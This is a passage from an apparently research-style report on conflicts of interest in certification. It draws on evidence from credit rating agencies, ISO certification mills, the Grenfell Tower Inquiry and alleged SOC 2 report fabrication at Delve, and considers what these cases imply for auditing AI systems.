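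Some agencies advised banks on how to structure a deal to get the desired rating and then rated the deal (Baghai and Becker, *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, 2018). An agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating (Efing and Hau, *Structured debt ratings*, 2015). Efing and Hau also quote a 2004 S&P memorandum that gave client relationship managers a role in discussing rating criteria. The US Justice Department used the memorandum in a lawsuit that S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015.

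Banks are an imperfect parallel to AI implementers because a bank sells the rated securities itself and profits directly from a high rating, while an implementer gains only a satisfied client.

### Paid advice in India

In 2010 India's securities regulator began requiring rating agencies to disclose which of the companies they rated also paid them for other services, such as risk management advice. Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 bought such services at some point. Three agencies sold them: CRISIL (67% owned by S&P's parent), ICRA (half owned by Moody's) and CARE.

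The clients' ratings were about three notches higher than those of other companies in the same industries. That gap proves little, because the companies that bought advice tended to be larger, more profitable and less indebted. Baghai and Becker therefore compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. In simplified form, their equation for company i, agency j and year t is

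rating(i, j, t) = α × client(i, j, t) + company-year effect(i, t) + agency-year effect(j, t) + error.

The company-year effect absorbs everything that made the company safe or risky that year, and the agency-year effect absorbs how strict the agency was in general. The remaining term, α, measures how much higher or lower an agency rated a company that paid it for other services. These companies got ratings about 0.3 notches higher from the agency they paid for those services than from other agencies.

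Clients that paid larger fees tended to get higher ratings. By the paper's strictest estimate, a client that paid the median fee of 0.52 million rupees (about $7,600) would gain about 0.15 notches, and one that paid 5 million rupees would gain about 0.65. The paper's summary states that doubling the fee adds about 0.4 notches, which is more than its equation implies.

An average gap of 0.3 notches would rarely change an investor's decision. But the gap was about one notch among companies whose ratings differed between agencies and were just below AA− or BBB−, two thresholds that matter in regulations and contracts. Baghai and Becker treat this figure with caution because they selected these companies by their ratings, which were also the outcome they were trying to explain. The main estimate is also narrow, because it depends on companies that had ratings from several agencies and bought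 advice from some but not all of them. Such companies may care unusually strongly about their ratings.

The agencies kept advisory work separate from ratings by placing it in specialised subsidiaries, and CRISIL had a written policy to shield its analysts from the influence of commercial relationships. The higher ratings appeared despite these measures. Because they also appeared after disclosure had become compulsory, Baghai and Becker suspect that the bias was larger before disclosure was required.

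### Were the clients simply better?

An agency that advises a company learns things about it that other agencies don't know. It may have rated its clients higher because it found they were safer than they looked. In *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, a summary of their paper, Becker and Baghai explain how default rates can separate this explanation from leniency.

Suppose an agency that advises a company rates it BBB, while an agency that doesn't advise it rates it BBB−. If the first agency's higher ratings reflect strengths that the other missed, its BBB clients should default no more often than other BBB companies. If the ratings are lenient, some of those clients belong in a lower category, and the group will default more often.

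Over the following year, the clients' default rate was between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points higher than that of other companies with the same rating. The average for the whole sample was 3.8%. This also contradicts a related defence, that the advice had made the clients safer in ways only the adviser could see, because safer companies would have defaulted less.

The default test is weaker than the ratings test in one respect. Baghai and Becker had to compare different companies, because a company that defaults does so whichever agency rated it. Their strictest version compares clients with non-clients that got the same rating from the same agency in the same year. Clients still defaulted significantly more often, but the size of the fee no longer made a significant difference. Among companies below investment grade, clients' default rate was about 12 percentage points higher, but fewer than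 50 of the 6,597 observations in that group were of clients.

The data can't show whether the agencies knowingly favoured their clients or the clients learned from the advice how to exploit the agencies' models, but investors lose in both cases. The same problem arises with implementers, who may teach a company what auditors look for without making its AI any safer.

### More business, better ratings

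Efing and Hau studied something closer to a referral tie. For each structured deal, they added up all the debt that the same bank asked the same agency to rate in the six months before and after. They tested whether agencies that got more of a bank's business rated its deals more favourably.

A deal can have many tranches with different ratings, so they combined the ratings into a single score. They estimated how much more interest investors usually demanded at each rating than at AAA, then averaged these figures, weighting each tranche by its size. A lower score therefore means better ratings. They estimated that investors wanted about 0.26 percentage points more for an A tranche than for an AAA tranche, and 2.61 points more for one below investment grade. A deal that was 80% AAA, 15% A and 5% below investment grade would score 0.17 points, or 17 basis points. If an agency raised the bottom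 tranche to BBB, the score would fall to about 8 basis points.

The main sample had 1,404 deal-agency pairs, from 672 mostly European deals issued between 1999 and 2011. Efing and Hau controlled for the share of loans in arrears, the reserves and guarantees behind each deal, and lasting differences between banks. They calculated that an increase of one standard deviation in shared business, roughly a fourfold increase, improved the score by 41%, or about 4 basis points on an average of 10. The effect appeared at all three agencies and was stronger for deals with many tranches and for those issued in the boom years of 2004 to 2006.

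A simpler comparison in a larger sample gives a similar result. On average, Moody's rated 33% of a deal below AAA, but only 25% when the client was among its top 5% by volume. Where data on arrears existed, the loans behind these clients' deals were more often overdue.

The findings don't establish whether the business or the generous ratings came first. An agency may favour a bank that brings it business, or a bank may bring more business to an agency that already rates its deals generously. In the second case lenient agencies would grow, as lenient certifiers can. Efing and Hau got similar results when they counted only business after the deal, but the order is still unclear, because a bank could reward an agency for a good rating with later business.

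He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found, according to Efing and Hau, that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage-backed securities from issuers with a large market share. This suggests that investors suspected the agencies of favouring large issuers and wanted compensation. Yields reflect what investors believed, so this evidence of favouritism depends on investors having been right. Efing and Hau instead compared the ratings with the condition of the loans. They also found the link between shared business and better ratings in a larger sample of 4,337 deals, although most of these lacked some of the data on credit risk.

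Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, a commentary on this research, reports that between 1980 and 2010 Moody's downgraded structured securities more than ten times as often as it upgraded them. It upgraded municipal and sovereign debt slightly more often than it downgraded it. Structured securities were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, so the pattern is consistent with a bias towards its best customers, though these securities were also newer and harder to rate.

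### Two departments, one model

The strongest evidence about judgment comes from inside a single agency. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang examined 355 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 2002 and 2007. CDOs are pools of debt sold in tranches. The agency's ratings department dealt with the banks and helped bring in business, while its surveillance department monitored the CDOs after they were rated. Both departments used the same model, and the first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating.

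The model needs an assumption about how likely the debts in the pool are to fail together. If they fail independently, losses rarely reach the top tranche, but if they tend to fail together, even AAA holders can lose money. The surveillance department assumed the debts were more likely to fail together in 58.6% of cases and less likely in 38.9%. It also judged the debts at least one notch worse in 36.8% of cases and at least one notch better in 9.9%.

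Changes in the pools between the two reports, or a worsening market, do not seem to explain the differences. They also appeared in pools that were complete or nearly complete when the agency rated them, and they were already large before the crisis year of 2007. The surveillance department's estimate of how likely the debts were to default together also predicted later downgrades better. The further it exceeded the first estimate, the more notches the AAA tranches later lost. The difference between the two reports' assumptions about the quality of the debts did not predict these downgrades.

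By the surveillance department's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for that rating. Griffin and Tang found little sign that the agency acted on these results. The surveillance staff had less contact with the customer than the ratings analysts did. They probably weren't more talented or better equipped, since the ratings analysts were commonly thought to have higher pay and more colleagues.

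Griffin and Tang found that the AAA portions of 916 CDOs were on average 12.1% larger than the agency's model implied. So analysts could also depart from the model after choosing its inputs.

### Competition and rating shopping

An issuer shops for ratings when it consults several agencies and publishes only the opinions it likes. This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each make random errors with a standard deviation of one notch, and their ratings are too high as often as too low. An issuer that always publishes the highest of the three gets a rating about 0.85 notches too high on average.

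Benmelech and Dlugosz found signs of ratings shopping in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009). Agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches that had only one rating, as one would expect if the issuer had hidden the others. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, which leaves less room for shopping.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang argued in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that agencies also cater to issuers by matching a lenient rival. In their data, agencies adjusted ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more generous. Investors paid more for AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P, yet these defaulted more often than tranches rated by only one, so a second rating adds little assurance when both agencies are competing for the same customer.

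Becker and Milbourn tested how competition affected the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but the growth varied greatly between industries. Where Fitch's share grew more, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. In one estimate, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

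Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which gave it less reason to protect that reputation. Shopping is an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays.

### Contrary results

In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings once they accounted for unobserved features of industries that might have affected both. The case against competition is therefore weaker than Becker and Milbourn's figures suggest. Becker and Milbourn also cite research by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that previously had only one agency.

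Butler and Cornaggia (2012) looked directly at fees in a small sample of American bonds whose prospectuses disclosed them. According to Baghai and Becker, the study found no statistically significant relation between the fee paid to the agency and the rating. The margins of error were wide, so the sample may have been too small to detect a modest bias. The fees were also for the rating itself, and such fees may leave less room for favours than payments for advice do.

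Covitz and Harrison (2003) concluded that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. Much of the evidence of bias comes from structured debt, where outsiders had little information to check a rating against. Ordinary corporate ratings appear to have been more reliable, although the Indian results show some bias there too.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers inflate ratings by shopping among agencies, but argues that agencies would not become more accurate merely because issuers stopped choosing and paying them. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) offer some evidence that payment matters. They found that ratings from Rapid Ratings, which is paid by its subscribers, were timelier and more accurate than Moody's. But they compared only two firms, so it's hard to tell whether the difference came from who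 pays or from something else about the firms.

### What the reforms changed

Since 2009, Rule 17g-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has barred agencies from rating structured products on which they or their affiliates advised. Baghai and Becker doubt that the ban makes much difference, because an agency may still tell a bank how it would rate a proposed deal, and the bank may then adjust the deal. The line between feedback and advice is hard to enforce. The rule also came after the market had collapsed, so comparing ratings before and after it would reveal little about its effect.

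The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further than earlier reforms. Zhou and Kumar (2012), in *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against the Credit Rating Agencies*, summarise it as a call for tighter regulation and more disclosure. It also made agencies easier to sue and required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings, but also issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by rating bonds more harshly, which didn't make the ratings more accurate.

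The evidence on government debt ratings is more encouraging. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and concludes that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for Al Franken's plan to have a board assign rating agencies to new structured products, so that banks could no longer choose who rated their products. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the idea. SEC staff reported in 2012, but the Commission did not adopt the plan, so its effects can't be measured.

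Since 2013, the European Union has required rotation for agencies that rate re-securitisations, which are securities built from earlier structured debt. An agency can generally rate new re-securitisations with underlying assets from the same originator for no more than four years. Few banks were still issuing these products by 2013, and smaller agencies are exempt, so the rule has applied to too few cases to show whether rotation works.

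In 2018 India's regulator barred rating agencies from most other business and gave them two years to move it into separate companies. Baghai and Becker had found that agencies gave higher ratings to their advisory clients, even when a subsidiary gave the advice, so moving the business into separate companies may change little if the same owner still collects the profits. Repeating their comparison on later years would be a good way to test this.

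### How far the comparison reaches

AI certification has no equivalent of a default. Even with defaults, feedback on credit ratings is slow. Becker and Milbourn note that many corporate bonds are first rated ten or even twenty years before they fall due. By the time anyone noticed a pattern of underpayments by Hartwell's claims agent, Hartwell might have replaced the model.

Several assessors' views of the same company could be compared without data on defaults, but a company like Hartwell normally buys only one certificate. The lack of a second certificate also weakens an argument for leaving conflicted assessors alone. Money and Banking favours disclosure over a ban on rating agencies' other services because investors can often consult several ratings and discount a suspect one. It accepts stricter rules for auditors because each company has only one, and a company normally has only one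 AI certifier too.

The two-department method transfers better to AI assurance. A team with no contact with the implementer could recheck an assessment within months. For a model evaluation, it could run the same attacks on the same version and see whether the agent fails. For a management system, though, the recheck might only produce a second opinion on whether a policy is adequate. Griffin and Tang could show which department had been right only because the CDOs later deteriorated.

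The size of the bias in credit ratings doesn't carry over to AI certificates, because a certificate has no notches and a small favour changes the result only for a company on the borderline. The Indian results were strongest near the most important rating thresholds, which suggests looking for bias among borderline clients first. But the Indian companies paid their raters directly, whereas an implementer's influence comes from the clients it may send next. Efing and Hau's banks are a better comparison in that respect, though the largest brought an agency more than $100 billion of debt to rate, and no AI implementer yet brings a certifier business on anything like that scale.

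Insurance claims might eventually provide an outcome measure closer to a default. When an insurer pays a claim for harm done by a certified agent, it records the date, cause and amount. If AIUC published the claims on the agents it insures, along with who audited each agent and who referred the client, researchers could test whether referred clients' agents cause more losses than those of other clients with the same certificate. These data would omit uninsured agents and any harm that nobody claimed for.

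## How did certification mills arise in ISO certification?

Companies have been buying management-system certificates for nearly forty years, but there is still no reliable measure of their outcomes. ISO 9001, for quality management, dates from 1987, and ISO 14001, for environmental management, from 1996. Many of the same certifiers conduct ISO 42001 audits under the same general rules, so the older standards are probably the best guide to how AI certificates will fare.

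Like ISO 42001, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 cover how a company manages its work, and neither sets a maximum number of defects or a limit on pollution. A consultant who has written the policies and records for one factory can adapt them for the next, and a trade in preparing companies for certification grew up around the standards. *Audit fees and auditor independence* (Dogui, Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2014) reports that by 2010 more than a million organisations had adopted ISO 9001, and there were over 257,000 certificates for ISO 14001.

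Some customers consider bids only from certified suppliers. If they check only that a supplier has a certificate, the supplier gains little by choosing a strict certifier. Many small companies probably ask their consultant to recommend a certifier, as Hartwell did, though nobody seems to have measured how often.

An invented example shows how this can favour a certification mill, a certifier that issues certificates with little or no real examination. Suppose a careful certifier charges $6,000 for a five-day audit and pays its auditor $800 a day, which leaves $2,000. A mill that audits for only one day could charge $4,000, pay its auditor $800 and the consultant $1,000 for the introduction, and keep $2,200. The client also saves $2,000, so only the relying party loses.

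### Unaccredited, weak and forged certificates

People often call certificates "fake" for three different problems, one of which is lack of accreditation. An unaccredited certificate comes from a certifier that no recognised accreditation body has checked, though the certifier may be honest and operate legally. China had 1,214 certifiers in 2025, and its national accreditation body, CNAS, accredited 340, according to Li (2026), in *我国认证认可检验检测2025年度统计数据发布*. Certifiers in China need a government licence, so more than 70% of them were licensed but not accredited by CNAS.

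In a weak audit, the auditor stays too briefly, samples too little or doesn't understand the business. Accredited certifiers can also carry out weak audits. A forged certificate is one that the named certifier never issued.

If Hartwell sent its insurer a forged certificate, the insurer could find out by asking the certifier. The insurer could also look up the certifier's accreditation in the accreditation body's register, though it would need to know which bodies to trust, because some certifiers display the logo of an "accreditor" that no government recognises. But it would have no way to spot a weak audit, because the certificate and the register entry would look the same as after a careful one.

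### What ISO auditors think of client payment

Dogui and colleagues interviewed 36 people involved in ISO 14001 certification in Canada: 15 auditors, nine consultants, six managers of certifiers, three environmental managers at certified companies, and three people who assessed certifiers for the Standards Council of Canada, the accreditation body.

About 75% of respondents considered it normal for clients to pay their certifiers. About 55%, including all 15 auditors, thought this did not harm independence. They pointed out that the client pays for an audit whether or not it passes, and that auditors' own pay generally doesn't depend on the value of the contract. About 25% saw a threat, but few could give examples. One freelance auditor estimated that certifiers stretched the limits of what was acceptable in 30% of cases, but this is one person's guess and is hard to reconcile with the auditors'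 unanimous view that client payment was harmless.

The same auditor also managed a consulting firm, as did at least one of the other seven freelance auditors. So one person may prepare some companies for certification and audit others. A certifier that hires such an auditor might hope she will refer her consulting clients to it, though the interviews provide no evidence of this.

About 80% of the interviewees said that a client's size and resources did not affect independence. But two-thirds of the auditors who discussed the point admitted that size and resources affected how rigorous an audit was. Small companies got easier audits because they could not afford long ones. Two lead auditors said they sometimes went over small businesses faster. An auditor may see this as reasonable, but a small factory can pollute more than a large one, and a customer who reads its certificate won't know that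 the audit was shorter.

All the interviewees worked in or with the certification business, and most joined the study because another participant had recommended them, so the sample may have favoured like-minded people. Dogui and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees' financial dependence on the audits probably influenced their answers. They also cite contrary research by Ammenberg and colleagues (2001), which concluded that client payment gives auditors a reason to be more rigorous.

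The study's main questions concerned fees, competition and client size, not who had recommended the certifier, so it can't show how common referrals are or whether they affect the result. The case against referrals in ISO certification rests on anecdotes and on reasoning like that in the worked example. Even the complaints in the trade press are often about certifiers in general. In 2003, for example, Environmental Data Services wrote of managers who just wanted "a badge on the wall" and warned that some certifiers would oblige them.

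### Does a certificate reflect what the company does?

A company can satisfy an auditor without changing much. Boiral's *Corporate greening through ISO 14001* (2007) examined nine certified Canadian organisations and found that they tended to adopt the standard ceremonially, with an ambiguous effect on how they managed their environmental impact. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

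A larger study, *Environmental management certification and environmental performance* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and Díaz de Junguitu González de Durana, 2020), analysed the figures that Spanish organisations published in 414 environmental statements. The organisations were registered under the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS), a European counterpart to ISO 14001, and outside verifiers had checked every statement. Only 48.27% of about 6,700 indicators showed a net improvement.

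This shows that a customer who takes registration as a sign of improving performance will often be wrong. The verifiers were not necessarily lax, because a verifier may correctly confirm that a company's pollution has risen. The scheme may also have had some effect, because unregistered organisations might have done worse.

Studies of whether ISO 14001 improves performance have been inconclusive. Companies choose whether to seek certification, so a certified company may have been cleaner from the start. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones also groups the clients of careful certifiers with those of mills. To measure the harm mills do, researchers would need to compare the clients of strict and lenient certifiers on an outcome the certifiers do not control, such as pollution readings or product recalls.

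### Fraud and shortcuts in China

Chinese regulators have examined the audits directly. China National Radio's *斩断虚假认证黑色产业链！* (2026) describes six cases published in September 2026 by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which licenses certifiers. The most serious concerned Beijing Haihang Shidai Certification Centre. Its auditors skipped required site visits, and it forged audit files and issued false conclusions. It also worked outside its licence and failed to withdraw certificates from companies that no longer qualified. The Beijing regulator revoked its licence, confiscated 4.18 million yuan of illegal income and fined it 311,000 yuan. Haihang Shidai did issue the certificates, but it did so fraudulently.

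The regulator in Shanxi province found that Tianzhun Certification had done the first stage of a quality-management audit without visiting the client, on the grounds that the client had come from another certifier and had a mature system. Tianzhun then cut the number of audit days, on the grounds that its team was experienced and efficient. Neither reason was valid under the rules. The regulator confiscated 5,000 yuan of income and fined Tianzhun 70,000 yuan. Tianzhun may have wanted to keep the client happy, since a client that has switched certifiers once can do so again, but the regulator did not report any pressure from the client.

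In Shanghai, Tianwei Certification Technology softened its verdicts on factories making power banks, accepted corrections that did not meet the requirements, and let the factories keep their certification. The regulator revoked Tianwei's authority to certify power banks and lithium-ion batteries under China's compulsory product scheme.

Henan Qijian Certification used auditors without the right expertise to issue 28 quality-management certificates to ten companies. After further audits, which were something close to a back-check, 19 of the certificates stood and nine did not. So a weak audit doesn't necessarily mean the company deserved to fail, although about a third of these certificates could not be justified. The sample is tiny, and the regulator did not report who carried out the further audits.

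The regulator did not report a referral tie in any of these four cases. Its reports focus on what the certifier did, so a consultant could have been involved without being mentioned.

Spot checks suggest that such failings extend beyond a few rogue firms. In 2025, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation (2025) inspected ten randomly chosen certifiers and related businesses, and 215 certified or self-declaring companies. It often traced flaws at the companies back to their certifiers, and so found problems at 48 certifiers, 23 of which it suspected of breaking the law. Some audits were too short, and some auditors had invented or altered evidence. Some companies' management systems existed mainly on paper. The regulator concluded that most certifiers followed the rules, but it did not report how many had certified the sampled companies, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

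An inspection list from the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation includes a company that had 41 employees, although the national register showed its environmental management system as covering ten. Certifiers set the length of an audit partly by headcount, so such an error can shorten the audit. The regulator considered the breach minor and had the company and certifier correct their records.

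National enforcement has since grown. Fu (2026) reported in *对虚假检验检测“零容忍”* that by 23 October SAMR had revoked or cancelled the licences of 30 certifiers that year because they no longer met the legal conditions. It had also carried out priority inspections of 300 certifiers in voluntary schemes and revoked the licences of three for false certification. Local regulators had handled 135 cases and collected 17.72 million yuan in fines and confiscated income, or about 131,000 yuan per case. That is a small sum for a large certifier, so the threat of losing its licence probably matters more. Regulators can now punish the individuals responsible as well as the firm.

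SAMR also told online marketplaces to act against illegal middlemen and "ghost" testing. This instruction is the closest these official accounts come to describing a referral tie, but it concerned fraudulent test reports, not management-system certificates. It shows that brokers operate in a related market, but not how many clients they bring to certifiers.

### Pleasing the manufacturer before Grenfell

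In June 2017, a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products, had certified flammable panels on the tower's outside walls. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined the manufacturers, the certifiers and the accreditation body, and published its final report in 2024.

The BBA certified the Arconic panels in January 2008. Its staff knew that a panel's shape and fixing could affect how it burned, but the BBA never asked for fire tests of panels that fabricators had folded into shallow trays, called cassettes, which were used on the tower. It also let Arconic negotiate the wording of the certificate. The BBA went further with K15, an insulation product made by Kingspan. It issued a certificate describing K15's fire performance without any test data for the product, and until December 2013 it effectively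 let Kingspan dictate that part of the text.

The Inquiry traced these failures to the conflict between attracting customers and examining their products rigorously. It found "an ingrained willingness to cultivate customers", at least commercially valuable ones. It reached similar conclusions about Local Authority Building Control, which also issued certificates for K15 and ignored several warnings that they were wrong. Dishonest manufacturers also deceived both bodies, but the Inquiry held that rigorous procedures would have protected the BBA.

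At the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran large-scale fire tests, the problem was instead that the manager of the test hall in effect became an implementer for a product he was testing. After a wall system containing insulation from another manufacturer, Celotex, failed a test in February 2014, he advised the company on how to improve it. The second test, in May, included extra fire-resistant boards that did not appear in the report, and the Inquiry found that he had known about them. He had never been trained in independence and did not know where to draw the line between testing and advising.

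The Inquiry describes commercial pressure and deception by manufacturers that dealt directly with their assessors. It does not attribute the failures to paid introductions or to consultants who steered clients to the BBA. The findings are still relevant to referrals, because if one manufacturer's business was enough to weaken a certifier's judgment, a consultant who controls many clients could plausibly do the same.

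### Why accreditation did not prevent this

UKAS, the British accreditation body, had accredited both the BBA and BRE for years. Its assessors visited each organisation annually, rarely unannounced, and aimed to cover all its accredited activities at least once every four years. Since they could check only a sample of the work, they relied on each organisation to audit itself and report serious failures. The BBA learned in 2014 that its K15 certificate contained a very serious error, but it neither told UKAS nor recorded the error where an assessor would find it.

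UKAS also missed its own targets. Between 2008 and 2016 it assessed the BBA's certification of wall and cladding products once, in 2009. Over the same period it watched only one of BRE's large-scale fire tests, in 2016, though its policy required it to watch one every four years.

During the visits that did take place, UKAS mainly checked whether the BBA had followed the steps in its contracts with manufacturers. Arconic's contract described the fire assessment with little more than the phrase "behaviour under fire", so an assessor could not tell from it what the BBA should have done. The same problem could arise with ISO 42001 if an accreditation body checked whether an auditor had completed every form but not whether the evidence supported the auditor's conclusions.

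Even after the fire, UKAS did not at first become much stricter. When it examined the BBA's certificate for Arconic's panels in July 2017, it demanded only two corrections, both of which the BBA had already identified. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012 and had contributed to the 2009 assessment, but UKAS's policy required a gap of only two years before assessing a former employer. In 2021, another UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE. When BRE objected, UKAS replaced the report with a milder version without consulting the assessor, and later withdrew that version too. He then carried out the next routine assessment and made numerous adverse findings, but by then the focus had moved from past failures to BRE's current performance.

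UKAS is a not-for-profit company that gets most of its income from the organisations it accredits. Dogui and colleagues found the same arrangement in Canada, where one of the Standards Council's assessors said, "We are making money because we accredit certification bodies." The assessor called this a dilemma because the same people also make decisions about those certifiers. The Inquiry thought that UKAS had relied too much on trust and that its powers were too weak, but it did not conclude that fees had made UKAS lenient.

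An accreditation body's strongest power was to suspend or withdraw accreditation, but accreditation was voluntary, so a certifier could operate without it. A certifier may also be able to choose its accreditation body. Britain has one national body, and European rules generally send certifiers to the one in their own country, but several compete in the United States. Many of these bodies recognise one another's accreditations, so a certifier that dislikes one may be able to apply to another and still have its certificates accepted abroad. There seems to be no public count of how often certifiers switch to avoid scrutiny. But because they may be able to switch, an accreditation body, like a certifier, can lose income by being strict.

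In their defence, accreditation bodies cannot repeat every audit and must rely to some extent on the certifier's honesty. Two of the Canadian assessors accepted that auditors could become complacent but said this was very rare, and others in the study regarded the Standards Council's checks and disciplinary powers as a real deterrent. UKAS told the Grenfell Inquiry that its systems needed improvement, and changed its terms so that confidentiality no longer covers fraud or risks to health and safety. After the Inquiry's report, it said it had already learned important lessons from Grenfell and changed its assessments. The argument about limited resources is fair, but it doesn't excuse UKAS for missing a four-year schedule it had set itself.

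The British government has chosen to add a regulator. Organisations that test and approve construction products will need a licence from it, according to BMTA's *UK Government responds to Grenfell Tower Inquiry with key reforms* (2025). The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists nine of the Inquiry's 28 recommendations on the construction industry as complete.

China already has compulsory licensing, and Haihang Shidai held a licence while it forged files. The regulator, SAMR, could at least shut it down, which no accreditation body can do. But LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues the Action Plan for Enhancing Professional Competence in Quality Certification* (2025) reports that the regulator still counts certification's weak public credibility among the main problems to solve by 2030. In September 2026, SAMR tightened the licence conditions by raising standards for certifiers'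 staff and adding detail to the rules for on-site checks. Existing certifiers have a six-month transition period, according to China National Radio's *市场监管总局发布《认证机构资质许可审查通则》* (2026), so it is too early to tell whether the rules work.

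## What went wrong when compliance software firms sent clients to auditors?

Only a licensed accountant can sign a SOC 2 report, whereas anyone can issue an ISO certificate. This requirement should hinder certification mills, but many clients now reach the accountant through a seller of compliance software. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, describes these sellers as a "front door" to the SOC 2 market. Sean Linton, an audit partner who chairs the AICPA's working group on these reports, says there are dozens of them and that they dominate online search results for SOC 2 services.

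If Hartwell signed up with such a seller, the software would connect to Hartwell's systems, collect evidence such as the list of people who can open the claims files, and show it to the auditor on a dashboard, replacing dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Most sellers are not accounting firms, so they can't give the audit opinion themselves. Some refer clients to auditors, and some have built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with operations overseas.

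### Speed, price and templates

Some sellers promise a result in weeks or even hours. They make the promise before any auditor has seen the client, so an auditor who accepts the referral may have to accept the deadline too. Linton complained that sellers try to dictate how auditors work without understanding the professional standards. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, described reports that were identical except for the client's logo.

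Journal of Accountancy also warns that a few firms with few examiners could sign most of a network's reports, and notes that some marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. The article gives no figures for any one firm. For illustration, five examiners who each work 220 days a year have 1,100 working days between them. If they signed 1,000 reports in that year, they could spend about one day on each, including writing it.

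Linton said mid-sized accounting firms face intense pressure on fees. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* describes new entrants, including individual accountants, who offer SOC reports at steep discounts. These complaints come from firms that lose business to cheaper competitors, and the magazine belongs to the accountants' professional body. Neither source measures how many reports are poor.

The sellers reply that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and more accessible. Linton accepts part of this, and the tools do help a small company that would otherwise spend months gathering files. Time saved in collecting evidence need not shorten the auditor's examination, and an auditor might even use it to test more. But a seller's promised date or a low fee could leave too little time for the examination.

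### How Delve grew

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve, a compliance software firm, in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. In July 2025 it raised $32 million in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners. In *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* (2025), Insight Partners said Delve had more than 500 clients and promised that AI agents would get companies "compliant in days". By March 2026, Delve claimed more than 1,700 clients.

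Some of this growth came from clients' recommendations. Insight Partners' *Behind the Investment* describes founders who publicly thanked Delve and recommended it to other founders. They knew from experience how painless the process was, but few could judge how carefully the auditor had examined them, and those who passed easily had little reason to ask.

The most detailed account of what Delve sold comes from its main accuser, an anonymous writer whose employer was a client. Delve offered the writer's company SOC 2 for $15,000, and the company bargained the price down to $6,000, including ISO 27001 (the international standard for information security) and a penetration test (an attempt by specialists to break into a system). Delve allegedly told the company that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. If the price included the auditors' fees, as the account implies, this was a bundled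 sale.

### The leak and the allegations

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred Delve clients, claiming that Delve had left a spreadsheet public with links to their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik wrote to clients a few days later, blaming human error for the public spreadsheet. He confirmed that it linked to draft reports but assured clients that their audits were valid.

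On 18 March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), a long analysis of the leaked files. DeepDelver counted 494 of the 575 files as SOC 2 reports and the other 81 as ISO 27001 forms. A stock sentence about software that scans devices automatically and an oddly worded one about cloud infrastructure each appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports.

The auditors' test results are harder to explain than the shared descriptions, which might only mean that clients had accepted the same template. All 259 of the Type 2 reports, which cover a period of months, stated that certain controls could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, no client had suffered a security incident, made significant changes to key staff or lost a customer during that period. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report.

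Suppose each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers for three months. The chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion. Even if each company's chance were 99%, the chance for all 259 would be only 7%. So either the results were placeholders that auditors were supposed to replace, or many of them were false.

DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the conclusions first. Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the client had supplied a description of its business, a network diagram or a signature. This alone doesn't prove that the auditor had seen no evidence, because the client could have uploaded other material earlier. But DeepDelver also found drafts generated from what looked like test entries. One included an independent auditor's report even though nearly every field about the company contained only the letter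 "g".

Delve had reportedly told a client that the drafts were just a starting point. DeepDelver replied that published final reports matched the drafts. In the example shown in most detail, the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver asserts the same of every other company in the spreadsheet, but shows the comparison for only a few.

The other main allegation concerned evidence. According to DeepDelver, Delve's platform supplied completed risk assessments and minutes of board meetings that never took place, and clients only had to click to accept them. The writer admits that their own company accepted them this way, knowing that some of its policies were untrue, and kept quiet when customers asked about security. Because the admission is damaging, it makes the account somewhat more credible, though an anonymous writer risks less by confessing.

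### Delve's answer

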